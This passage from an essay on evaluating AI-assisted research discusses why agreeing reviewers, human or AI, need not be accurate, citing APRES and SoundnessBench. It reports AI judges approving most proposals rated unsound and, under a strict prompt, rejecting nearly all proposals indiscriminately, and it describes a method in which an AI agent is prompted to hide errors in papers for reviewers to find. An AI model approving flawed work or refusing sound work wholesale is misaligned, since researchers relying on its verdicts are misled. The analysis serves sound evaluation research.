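Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different flaws. Suppose a single reviewer finds 30 per cent of serious flaws. If each reviewer has an independent 30 per cent chance of finding each flaw, a panel of six will find 88 per cent of them. But if 30 per cent of flaws are obvious to everyone and the rest are invisible to everyone, a panel of six will find the same 30 per cent as one reviewer. The second panel finds far fewer flaws than the first, even though its members agree about every flaw and two members of the first panel would agree on only 58 per cent of flaws.

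Bowkis and colleagues add that the works themselves may share errors, because the agents that produce them have the same weights and training data. They imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but all rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave. Reviewers might judge each paper fairly and still be far too confident about the ten together. A comparison has a similar problem if all its assisted works come from one AI tool. If this made the works' qualities correlate at just 0.1, the variance of the average of 20 works would be 2.9 times what the usual formula gives, at least for a claim about AI tools in general.

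This argument is a prediction, not a measurement, and it applies most clearly to research that agents do alone. A human co-author may catch an agent's strange mistakes or rewrite a misleading passage. But agreement between reviewers can't settle the matter. Bowkis and colleagues think better interfaces, trained judges and structured deliberation such as Delphi could all improve human judgement, but probably not enough.

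### Why consistent AI reviewers may not be better judges

AI reviewers can agree closely without being accurate. The language models in *APRES* were often more consistent than the NeurIPS committees. They ranked papers by comparing them in pairs, and the top quarter counted as accepted.

The models may be consistent partly because their scores average more judgments. They made up to 20,000 comparisons for a test set of about 2,670 papers, or about 15 per paper, while a human committee had three or four reviewers. Human committees of that size would also be far more consistent, since the average of 15 reviewers with a reliability of 0.3 each would have a reliability of 0.87.

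The models' shared habits probably also explain some of their consistency. Agreement was highest between models from the same developer, and some pairs from different developers agreed less than a random baseline. If the models were consistent because they could all recognise quality, the developer should matter less. The rankings did contain some information, since highly ranked papers were more likely to have been accepted by the real conferences. But that is evidence of the models' accuracy, which is a separate question from their consistency.

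SoundnessBench has reference answers, so it can show when AI judges agree on the wrong verdict. Ho and colleagues tested 12 models, all now superseded. With an ordinary prompt, nine of them approved more than 70 per cent of the proposals that conference reviewers had rated as unsound. Two of the nine, LLaMA 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, approved 98.0 and 94.5 per cent, so they must have agreed on the wrong verdict for at least 92 per cent of these proposals. The reviewers had seen the full papers, whereas the models saw only the proposals. But when researchers who had also seen only the proposals supplied the reference answers, the models still approved an average of 65 per cent of those rated unsound.

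When Ho and colleagues gave the models a stricter prompt, telling them to reject any proposal that was not clearly strong, GPT-5.4 rejected all 1,099 and GPT-5.4-mini rejected all but one. The two models agreed almost perfectly, but their verdicts did not distinguish sound proposals from flawed ones.

Measuring accuracy requires cases with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. The same method could test the reviewers in a comparison of AI-assisted and unassisted work. The share of planted errors they find would measure their accuracy directly, though only for the kinds of error people know how to plant.
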